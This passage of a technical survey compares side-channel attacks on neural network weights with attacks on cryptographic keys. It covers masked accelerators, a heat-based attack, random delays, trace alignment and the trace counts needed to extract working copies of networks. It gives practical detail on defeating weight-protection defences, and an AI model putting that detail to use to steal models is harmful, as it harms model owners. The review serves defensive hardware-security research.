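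| First-order test | CPA, 100,000 traces | t-test, 2 million traces | t-test, 2 million traces, smaller network |

Dubey and colleagues proved that ModuloNET's masked building blocks are secure in a version of the probing model that includes glitches. They tested a smaller network, with 64 neurons per hidden layer, because two million inferences on the full one would have taken 44 days, at 1.9 seconds each, at the low clock speed they used for precise measurements. They found no leak in this test or in a further one on ten million traces covering a short stretch of the inference.

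### Breaking a masked network with heat

In 2021, Méndez Real and Salvador knew of no attack on a neural network with side-channel protection. In 2024, Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues attacked one such protected network, ModuloNET, in *Bake It Till You Make It*. The original design was not public, so they rebuilt it from its description.

A verification tool found a leak in the rebuilt circuit that converts between Boolean and arithmetic shares, where the chip wrote sensitive values to memory and read them back. Mehta and colleagues think the original team may have noticed and fixed this leak, since that team's tests had shown none. Mehta and colleagues fixed it in their own version, which then passed a t-test.

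Next they fed the network inputs that kept switching the bits in its memory between 0 and 1, which heated the chip. Masking requires the leakage of one share to be independent of the other, and at high temperatures this no longer held. The t-value crossed the threshold at some moments, and differential power analysis recovered secret weights. An external heater had a similar effect, but an attacker who can choose the inputs can heat the chip without a heater and without modifying the chip.

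### Threshold implementations and masked software

A threshold implementation protects against glitches by dividing each operation into parts, none of which handles all the shares of a value. A glitch within one part therefore cannot combine them all. This usually takes more shares. For example, a first-order AND needs three instead of two.

*A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* describes a dedicated chip that uses masking to protect both the weights and the inputs. Masking adds 64% to the chip's area and raises its energy use 5.5-fold, a considerable drawback for a battery-powered device.

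The 64% area figure is not directly comparable with BoMaNet's factor of 5.9, though it is far lower. Maji (2022) notes that the 64% covers memory as well as logic. BoMaNet's figure covers only logic, and its main memory did not grow.

Many small devices run neural networks in software on an ordinary microcontroller. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* presents masked software operations for these devices, with proofs that each operation is secure and that a program can combine them safely. These operations make inference about two to five times slower.

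In *ARMOR*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a 42% improvement in performance over earlier masked software. Their first-order masked design for binary networks uses look-up tables to extract the sign bit, which both the activation function and the choice of class depend on. They also removed flawed operations that had made earlier masked networks less accurate. The code released with *ARMOR* measures speed on a desktop-type processor, for a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, so the gain on a microcontroller may differ.

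### Cheaper defences that mask little or nothing

Rajabzadeh and Jahanian (2026), in *Information Leakage Mitigation to Protect the Convolutional Neural Networks*, report much lower overheads. They protected LeNet, a small convolutional network with 16-bit weights, on a reconfigurable chip. Three versions of the defence used 5%, 6% and 8% more logic. They recorded traces with a sensor circuit on the same chip. CPA recovered a weight from the unprotected network with 20,000 traces but failed against each protected version with 160,000.

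The version with the least overhead uses XOR to mask both numbers in a multiplication, multiplies them, and then corrects the result with another XOR. But the correction depends on the numbers as well as the mask. With a mask of 1, the chip computes 2 · 4 = 8 in place of 3 · 5 = 15, and 2 · 5 = 10 in place of 3 · 4 = 12. The first result needs a correction of 7 and the second a correction of 6. Rajabzadeh and Jahanian don't explain how the chip finds the correction without knowing the true product. The correction also leaves the true product unmasked at the output.

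The other two versions use the same kind of masked AND gate as BoMaNet, but seem to feed it ordinary inputs instead of shares. The gate would then mask its output but not its inputs. The defences reduced the correlation from 0.049 to between 0.021 and 0.038. With 160,000 traces, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.0025 for a given guess, so some leakage probably remains. Rajabzadeh and Jahanian's defences are at best partial masking, and they left t-tests and second-order attacks for future work.

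Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, designed a defence for Google's Edge TPU, a chip they could not modify. They train several versions of each layer's weights, and the device picks one version of each layer at random for every inference. Any combination of versions works about equally well. Each version is a complete, usable set of weights, so this is not masking, and an attacker who recovers one version of every layer has a working copy of the network.

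If a layer has four versions, each is used a quarter of the time. By the 1/p² rule for random timing, an attack on one version should need 16 times as many traces. This agrees with Kurian and colleagues, who found that protection grows with the square of the number of versions, while the model's size and running time grow linearly.

Convolutions may be less well protected. The Edge TPU's compiler accepts only fixed weights for convolutions, so the chip computes all four versions in every run, in random order, and keeps one result. All four therefore leak each time, and an attacker who sums over the possible positions might need only about four times as many traces.

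In its strongest form, the defence kept the t-value below 4.5 for most of a network and changed accuracy by less than 1%. But it works by increasing the variation within each group of traces and does not remove the difference between the groups' averages, so with enough traces the t-value would cross 4.5.

Compute-in-memory (CIM) chips perform multiplications where the weights are stored, which saves the energy of moving them. *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on the circuits that add up the products. *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2026) tests two defences. The first is a form of hiding that balances and obscures the signal. The second is designed to account for glitches, and it takes more area and time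 but protects better against advanced attacks.

### Why floating-point numbers are hard to mask

Arithmetic masking relies on two properties that integers that wrap round have and floating-point numbers lack. Adding the shares gives back exactly the original number, and a random mask makes the second share equally likely to be any value.

Suppose a chip masks 0.1 in the 16-bit format by subtracting 10. The second share rounds to −9.8984375, and adding 10 back gives 0.1015625. With a mask of 1,000, the second share rounds to −1,000, and adding 1,000 back gives 0. Small masks lose less precision, but they leave the second share close to the secret, which reveals the secret's approximate size.

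Boolean shares avoid the rounding problem because they work on individual bits. But adding two floating-point numbers involves comparing their exponents, shifting one fraction to line up with the other, adding the fractions, finding the first 1 in the result, shifting again and rounding. All these steps depend on secret data, so the chip has to use masked gates for them.

Masked multiplication also takes a lot of computation. In the 16-bit floating-point format, the fractions have 11 bits, counting the leading 1 that the format doesn't store. Multiplying two of them produces roughly 100 carries, and each carry takes at least one masked AND, even if only the input is masked and not the weight. With integers split into two arithmetic shares, the chip needs only one extra ordinary multiplication.

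A chip could also treat 16-bit floating-point numbers as integers. They are all whole multiples of 2⁻²⁴, so 41 bits can store any of them exactly, but their products would need about 81 bits. It is more practical to round the weights and the values passed between layers to small integers before masking, though this loses some accuracy. The Edge TPU already requires 8-bit integers. Dubey and colleagues chose binary networks for BoMaNet partly because floating-point circuits are too large and use too much power for small devices.

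None of the masked designs above uses floating-point arithmetic. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that networks can have billions of floating-point parameters. To mask a large language model in a 16-bit floating-point format, a developer would first have to convert it to integers. They would also need to mask functions more complicated than ReLU, such as softmax.

### What the tests leave out

Most of the masked networks are small and recognise handwritten digits. Masking may also be practical for larger ones. Dubey and colleagues note that extra layers in ModuloNET can reuse the same masked circuits, and that memory for the weights becomes the bottleneck first. But nobody has measured how well a large masked network resists attack.

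The usual t-test also can't detect a leak that depends only on the weights, since the weights are the same in both groups of traces. MaskedNet and BoMaNet could have such a leak because they split the inputs into shares but read the weights from memory unmasked.

Ordinary CPA can't easily use this leak either, because CPA needs a signal that changes with the input. A profiled attack could in principle use it if the attacker averaged many traces from the target to reduce noise. Masking the inputs would not prevent that attack.

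No one appears to have published a test of a masked neural network against a profiled or single-trace attack. Dubey and colleagues left profiled attacks on MaskedNet as an open problem and excluded them from the attacks ModuloNET is meant to withstand. Profiled attacks have broken masked AES software on small microcontrollers with only a few traces. Hardware that adds hundreds of numbers at once, as MaskedNet does, should be noisier and harder to read, but the published tests don't show how much harder.

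## Which assumptions about jitter, alignment and trace count differ between keys and weights?

Random timing and masking make an attacker collect more traces. Whether this stops an attack depends on how many traces the attack needs without the defence and how many the device will ever provide, and both numbers differ between weights and keys.

### A key takes ten traces, a network thousands

Qaiss and colleagues simulated traces that give the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of the running sum for every weight, with no noise or jitter. The simulated attacker runs CPA on one weight at a time. Because the traces are already perfect, better measuring equipment would not correct any weight the attack gets wrong.

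| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | – | 16 key bytes | fewer than 10 | exact key |
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 weights | 5,000 | copy as accurate as the original |
| Same network | 8 | 550,000 weights | 150,000 | some weights still wrong |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | 20,000 | copy as accurate as the original |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | 200,000 | attack fails near the last layer |

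All three networks sort small colour photographs into ten classes, and the smallest classifies 84.45% of them correctly. With 150,000 traces, the attack recovered that network's first layer exactly but made mistakes in several deeper layers.

The number of traces an attack needs depends more on a network's depth than on its size. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but nearly twice as many layers, and the attack on it failed even with ten times as many traces. Within VGG-11, an approximate copy of the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Computing time also becomes a limit. The failed attack on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 GPU hours, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

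Every trace contains leakage from all the weights, so a larger network doesn't need more traces just because it has more weights. The number needed depends on the weights that are hardest to tell apart from other candidate values. For the small network, 5,000 traces is about one for every 110 weights, whereas AES takes roughly one for every two key bytes.

### Sums that round to the same number

In a noise-free simulation, the first mistake can happen only when a wrong candidate gives the same predictions as the right one in every trace. Rounding makes this surprisingly common. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits of every result, and the attacker is trying to tell whether a weight is 1.21 or 1.22.

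| Running sum so far | Input | New sum if the weight is 1.21 | New sum if the weight is 1.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.363 | 0.366 |
| 52.4 | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| 52.4 | 9 | 63.3 | 63.4 |

The exact sums in the second row are 52.763 and 52.766, but the chip rounds both to 52.8. To tell the two weights apart, the attacker needs inputs that make the product large compared with the running sum.

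Qaiss and colleagues measured how often a weight and the next 16-bit number give the same result. The two products were the same for about a quarter of the inputs. For the second weight in a neuron, the running sums were the same about half the time. The rate approached 100% for weights late in a neuron with many inputs, because the running sum tends to grow as the chip adds more products. When the running sum is more than about 2,000 times as large as the product, adding the product doesn't change the sum.

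Two different sums can contain the same number of 1s, so Hamming weight cannot always tell the candidates apart. Hamming distance separates them better, so the attacker needed only 5,000 traces of the small network with Hamming distance but 20,000 with Hamming weight. AES has neither rounding nor near-identical candidates.

### Less variety and more mistakes in deeper layers

A cipher mixes its data until every intermediate value looks random. A classifier instead removes differences between its inputs, because it has to give thousands of different photographs of ships the same label. The values that reach its deeper layers therefore vary less from one photograph to the next, and many are zero. Correlation power analysis (CPA) relies on the signal changing with the data, so it gets less information from these layers.

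The choice of inputs can reduce this problem. Photographs of the kind the network was built for gave better results than random pixels in nearly every layer. Qaiss and colleagues also took advantage of the way a convolution applies each weight at many positions in the image. Their first attack on VGG-11 always used the same position and failed with 40,000 traces. It succeeded when they chose, for each weight, the position where the inputs varied most.

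Mistakes in recovered weights also carry forward, although later rounding often removes the effect of small ones. ReLU hides others by turning both the right and the wrong total into zero when both are negative. The attacker therefore cannot rely on later failures to reveal an earlier mistake, so Qaiss and colleagues doubt that going back to fix weights would help much.

A wrong sign is more serious. If none of a neuron's inputs is negative, reversing the sign of all its weights changes every predicted Hamming weight by the same amount, except where the sum is zero. A constant shift doesn't affect correlation, so the attacker may recover all the neuron's weights with their signs reversed. This happened in the last layer of the small network with 6,000 and 7,000 traces, and the copy consistently misclassified one type of object. A few labelled photographs were enough to find and fix the mistake.

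### When the measurements are noisy

Qaiss and colleagues then added noise to the simulated traces of the small network. With a standard deviation of 4, where 1 is the signal from a single bit, making a working copy took about 200,000 traces. With a standard deviation of 8 it took about 400,000, and with 16, 800,000 were not enough. They describe the growth as exponential, but the attack succeeded at only two of these noise levels, which is too few to establish the rate.

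To find out how noisy a real chip is, Qaiss and colleagues simulated the attack on a small GPU described in *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023). They raised the noise until their results matched the original ones, which happened at a standard deviation of 850. As in the original experiment, the network had random weights, and the attacker was given the correct earlier weights at each step. With 12.24 million traces, the simulated attack recovered 85.76% of the weights in the first layer and 76.39% in the second.

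A second simulation used a trained network of the same design, photographs as inputs and an attacker who had to rely on their own earlier guesses. With the same number of traces, the attacker recovered only 33.9% of the first layer and 1.74% of the second. The two simulations differ in their weights, inputs and handling of mistakes, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters most.

Much of the difficulty at this level comes from noise, which would also slow an attack on a key. The Hamming weight of a random byte has a variance of 2, so the SNR would be about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. By the formula c · (1 + 1/SNR), CPA on AES would need about 360,000c traces, or between 4 and 11 million if c is between 10 and 30. In principle, the 12.24 million traces that yielded only a third of the first layer of a trained network would therefore be enough for a complete AES key.

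These results apply to CPA on networks that use 16-bit floating-point numbers. The simulated attacker uses only one position of each convolution per trace, so the results are weak evidence about horizontal attacks that combine many positions. Qaiss and colleagues think integer networks may be easier to attack, but leave them to future work. Integer sums don't lose small products to rounding, but the data would still vary less in deeper layers.

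The measurements in *BarraCUDA* are consistent with this expectation. Recovering an 8-bit integer weight took about 300,000 traces on average, while 16-bit floating-point weights took up to 20 million. These figures do not prove it, because the two formats ran on different GPUs and the attacker had only 256 candidates for an integer weight but about 35,000 for a floating-point one.

### Keys expire, but stolen weights keep working

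A designer can limit how many traces an attacker gets of the same key. An ECDSA nonce is used for only one signature, blinding changes the values the chip processes on each run, and a device can replace its encryption key after a fixed number of messages. But some keys stay in a device for years, and an attacker can keep recording traces of them, as with weights.

Weights usually stay the same until the developer releases a new version of the network. A stolen copy of the old version still works as well as before, whereas a stolen key is useless for new messages once everyone has stopped using it. Devices of the same model also tend to share weights, so an attacker could buy several and record them in parallel. These recordings might be harder to combine than recordings from one device, because no two chips leak in exactly the same way.

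It is hard to limit the number of inferences without making the product less useful. A camera that analyses 30 frames a second runs its network about 2.6 million times a day. Attackers have recorded traces on this scale. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the *BarraCUDA* attack collected about 15 million traces in ten days, or 1.5 million a day.

### Repeating the same input

An attacker who repeats an input can average the recordings to reduce noise if they line up. This works on a neural network or a fixed-key cipher, but not on a blinded number or a nonce.

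Random delays weaken an operation's signal when the attacker averages recordings. If the operation is equally likely to fall at any of 100 positions, its signal in the average is spread over all 100, at a hundredth of its normal height. The attacker must then average 10,000 recordings to reduce the noise by the same factor. In *DL-SITM*, Gerlich, Breier and colleagues compare the effect of the delays to a low-pass filter, which blurs away short features.

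Their attack on AES shows one way to avoid the problem. It looks for pairs of encryptions whose internal values differ in only a few places. An earlier version needed the average of 1,000 traces to reveal these pairs, but Gerlich and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise them from averages of only four. The network still worked well when jitter shifted the traces by up to 15 measurements in either direction.

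Simple averaging fails against masking because it erases the run-to-run variation that an attack on two shares depends on. The attacker has to combine the measurements of the shares within each trace before averaging the results over many traces.

Masking therefore makes repetition much less efficient, but an attacker who can record for weeks may still succeed. Suppose each share leaks with an SNR of 0.01 and c is 10. By the formula for masking, the attack takes about 100,000 traces with two shares, 10 million with three and 1 billion with four. At 1.5 million traces a day, recording them would take less than two hours, about a week and almost two years, respectively. Two shares, the number used in the masked networks by Dubey and colleagues, would protect a key that the device replaces after 1,000 runs, but weights that never change would need four.

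### Lining up the traces

Most experiments on weights begin with traces that are already aligned. Fillo and colleagues used a start signal from the chip, which a commercial product is unlikely to provide, and looked only at the first 250 clock cycles after it. Qaiss and colleagues deliberately left alignment out of their simulations.

*BarraCUDA* is closer to a real attack in this respect. The chip had no defences, but the GPU's unsteady clock still put a lot of jitter in the traces. Horvath and colleagues started each recording when the radiation showed the first layer beginning. They first stretched and squeezed each trace to match a reference along its whole length, which helped them find the moments that leak but weakened the leakage. For the attack itself, they shifted the original traces to line up around one moment at a time. For the 16-bit network, recording took ten days and alignment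 took another one or two.

The later Kraken attack dealt with a smaller kind of natural jitter. A GPU doesn't always run a given group of threads in the same clock cycle, so the leakage from one operation can appear in any of several neighbouring cycles. Horvath and colleagues found that averaging over three to five cycles made the leakage easier to see. This is summing over positions on a small scale, and it has little downside because there are so few positions.

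Research on keys has made more progress with misaligned traces than research on weights. *A Deep-Learning Technique to Locate Cryptographic Operations in Side-Channel Traces* (2024) describes a neural network that finds and aligns encryptions protected by random delays, making an otherwise impossible attack succeed. Galli, Chiari and Zoni (2024) did the same for a randomised clock. Gohr and colleagues recovered whole key shares from heavily rotated traces, though rotation is an easier test than random delays.

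### Does the regular structure of inference help?

Inference repeats a few simple steps thousands of times, which gives an attacker many patterns to align. Puškáč and colleagues could clearly distinguish multiplications from activation functions in their traces, even with shuffling on. Because each activation function marks the end of a neuron or layer, an attacker can use this distinction to divide a trace into layers and then into single multiplications.

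A network's multiplications look so similar that an attacker can confuse one with the next. If random delays shift a trace by more than the length of one multiplication, an attacker who slides it along a reference trace may find a good match that is off by one multiplication. The attacker would then predict the running sum for the wrong weight.

Counting steps from a landmark avoids this only if the count is right. If the attacker missed or invented a step once in every 1,000, 97% of traces would be free of such errors for a neuron with 32 inputs, but only 46% for a neuron with 784. The attacker could throw away traces with the wrong total number of steps, since the architecture determines how many there should be.

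*Double Strike* suggests a similar check for networks that skip steps at random. The attacker groups the traces by where the important steps seem to fall and keeps the largest group, because wrong readings, unlike correct ones, usually disagree with one another. The attack recovered nearly all the important weights it targeted, but the test network had only 32 inputs per neuron and ran on a slow chip with clean traces.

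The regular structure therefore probably helps an attacker overcome simple delays, but the evidence is thin. Tyvodar and colleagues tested delays in activation functions, which hide the type of function but not the weights. No one appears to have published an attack on weights protected by random delays between the multiplications. Gohr and colleagues trained a neural network to read keys from raw, misaligned traces, but no one seems to have done the same for weights. Their method needs nearly identical steps in a fixed order. Inference provides these, but one step reveals much less about a 16-bit or 32-bit weight than about a key bit.

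As with ciphers, dummy multiplications with realistic data would be harder for the attacker to deal with than empty delays, because the attacker couldn't recognise them in the trace and each one would make the count wrong.

### How many mistakes can an attacker afford?

A key with one wrong bit is useless, but the attacker can quickly detect the error and try another key. An attack on a key can therefore stop well before it has recovered the whole key. Gerlich and colleagues estimate that their attack on AES would leave about 2⁴³ candidate keys, which an ordinary processor could search in a day or two. Fouque and colleagues recovered only some of the numbers in a Kyber key from the trace and calculated the rest from the public key.

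Searching through the remaining candidates doesn't work for weights. If an attacker knows 99% of the small network's weights and has narrowed each of the others to two candidates, 5,500 weights are still uncertain, which leaves 2⁵⁵⁰⁰ combinations. Changing one of these weights would barely affect the network's answers, so the attacker also couldn't easily tell whether a guess was right.

An attacker often does not need the exact weights. Qaiss and colleagues made a copy that was as accurate as the original despite having the wrong weights. It was also as useful as an exact copy for producing manipulated images that fool the original. This functional extraction took 5,000 traces, whereas 30 times as many had failed to give an exact copy.

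Even part of a network can be valuable to an attacker. The attacker can tell roughly where the attack begins to fail, because the best candidate for each weight no longer stands out from the others. They can then keep the layers before that point and retrain the rest. In the simulations, attackers who had recovered more layers needed fewer labelled photographs to match the original's accuracy. Retraining also worked for ResNet-18, which the attack never recovered completely.

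Deeper networks seem to tolerate mistakes in their weights less well. Horváth and colleagues disturbed the weights of three networks with 18, 50 and 152 layers, and the deeper networks lost more accuracy for the same amount of disturbance. They disturbed the weights at random, though, whereas mistakes in a real attack tend to fall on weights that are hard to distinguish, some of which have little effect.

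A test of a defence should therefore measure both how many weights the attacker recovered exactly and how well the stolen network works. Leaving a small error in every weight may not protect the network at all, whereas leaving 100 bits of a key unknown is enough to protect the key.

### The same jitter on a key and on a layer

If random delays put each operation at any of 100 positions with equal probability, and the attacker sums over those positions, the attack needs about 100 times as many traces. Fillo and colleagues always recovered their weight with 263 traces or more, so we assume that an attack on an AES key without the delays also takes 263. The times below use the recording rate of 1.5 million traces a day.

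| Secret | Traces without jitter | Traces with jitter | Recording time with jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key that changes after 1,000 runs | 263 | 26,300 | key changes too soon |
| First layer on a microcontroller | 263 | 26,300 | 25 minutes |
| First layer on a GPU, 8-bit integers | 300,000 | 30 million | 20 days |
| First layer on a GPU, 16-bit floating point | up to 20 million | up to 2 billion | up to 3.7 years |

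The microcontroller row assumes that every weight in the layer is as easy to recover as the one Fillo and colleagues attacked. Under this assumption, a larger layer takes more computing but no more recording. The delays protect the key completely but add less than half an hour to the theft of this layer. On a GPU, where the attack is already slow, the same delays could make it impractical.

The factor of 100 may be too low for a complete network. Summing over 100 positions adds the leakage of 99 other operations to the signal. If each varies as much as the Hamming weight of a random 16-bit number, together they act like noise with a standard deviation of about 20, even on a chip with no noise of its own. Qaiss and colleagues' attack on the small network failed with 800,000 traces when the noise had a standard deviation of 16, whereas 5,000 traces were enough to produce a working copy when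 there was no noise. The delays would therefore raise the number of traces more than 160-fold. For AES on the same ideal chip, the number would rise only from about 10 to about 1,000. An attacker who can cut the delays out of the traces avoids the increase in both cases.

| | Cryptographic keys | Neural network weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One run for a nonce, years for some device keys | Until the next version, and old copies still work |
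| Noise-free traces for CPA | Fewer than 10 for AES | 5,000 to more than 200,000 for a working copy |
| Limit on traces | Designers can replace or blind the secret | Every inference provides another trace |
| Repeating an input | Reduces noise only if the secret stays the same | Reduces noise unless jitter or masking interferes |
| Alignment in published attacks | Some work on raw or deliberately misaligned traces | Mostly a start signal, simple sliding or perfect simulated traces |
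| Attacks with one trace | Several, mainly where noise is low | None published for trained weights |
| Effect of a 100-fold rise in traces | Can outlast a short-lived key | Minutes on a small chip, possibly years on a GPU |
| Mistakes | The final key must be exact, but the attacker can test candidates | Many small mistakes do no harm, but they are hard to find |
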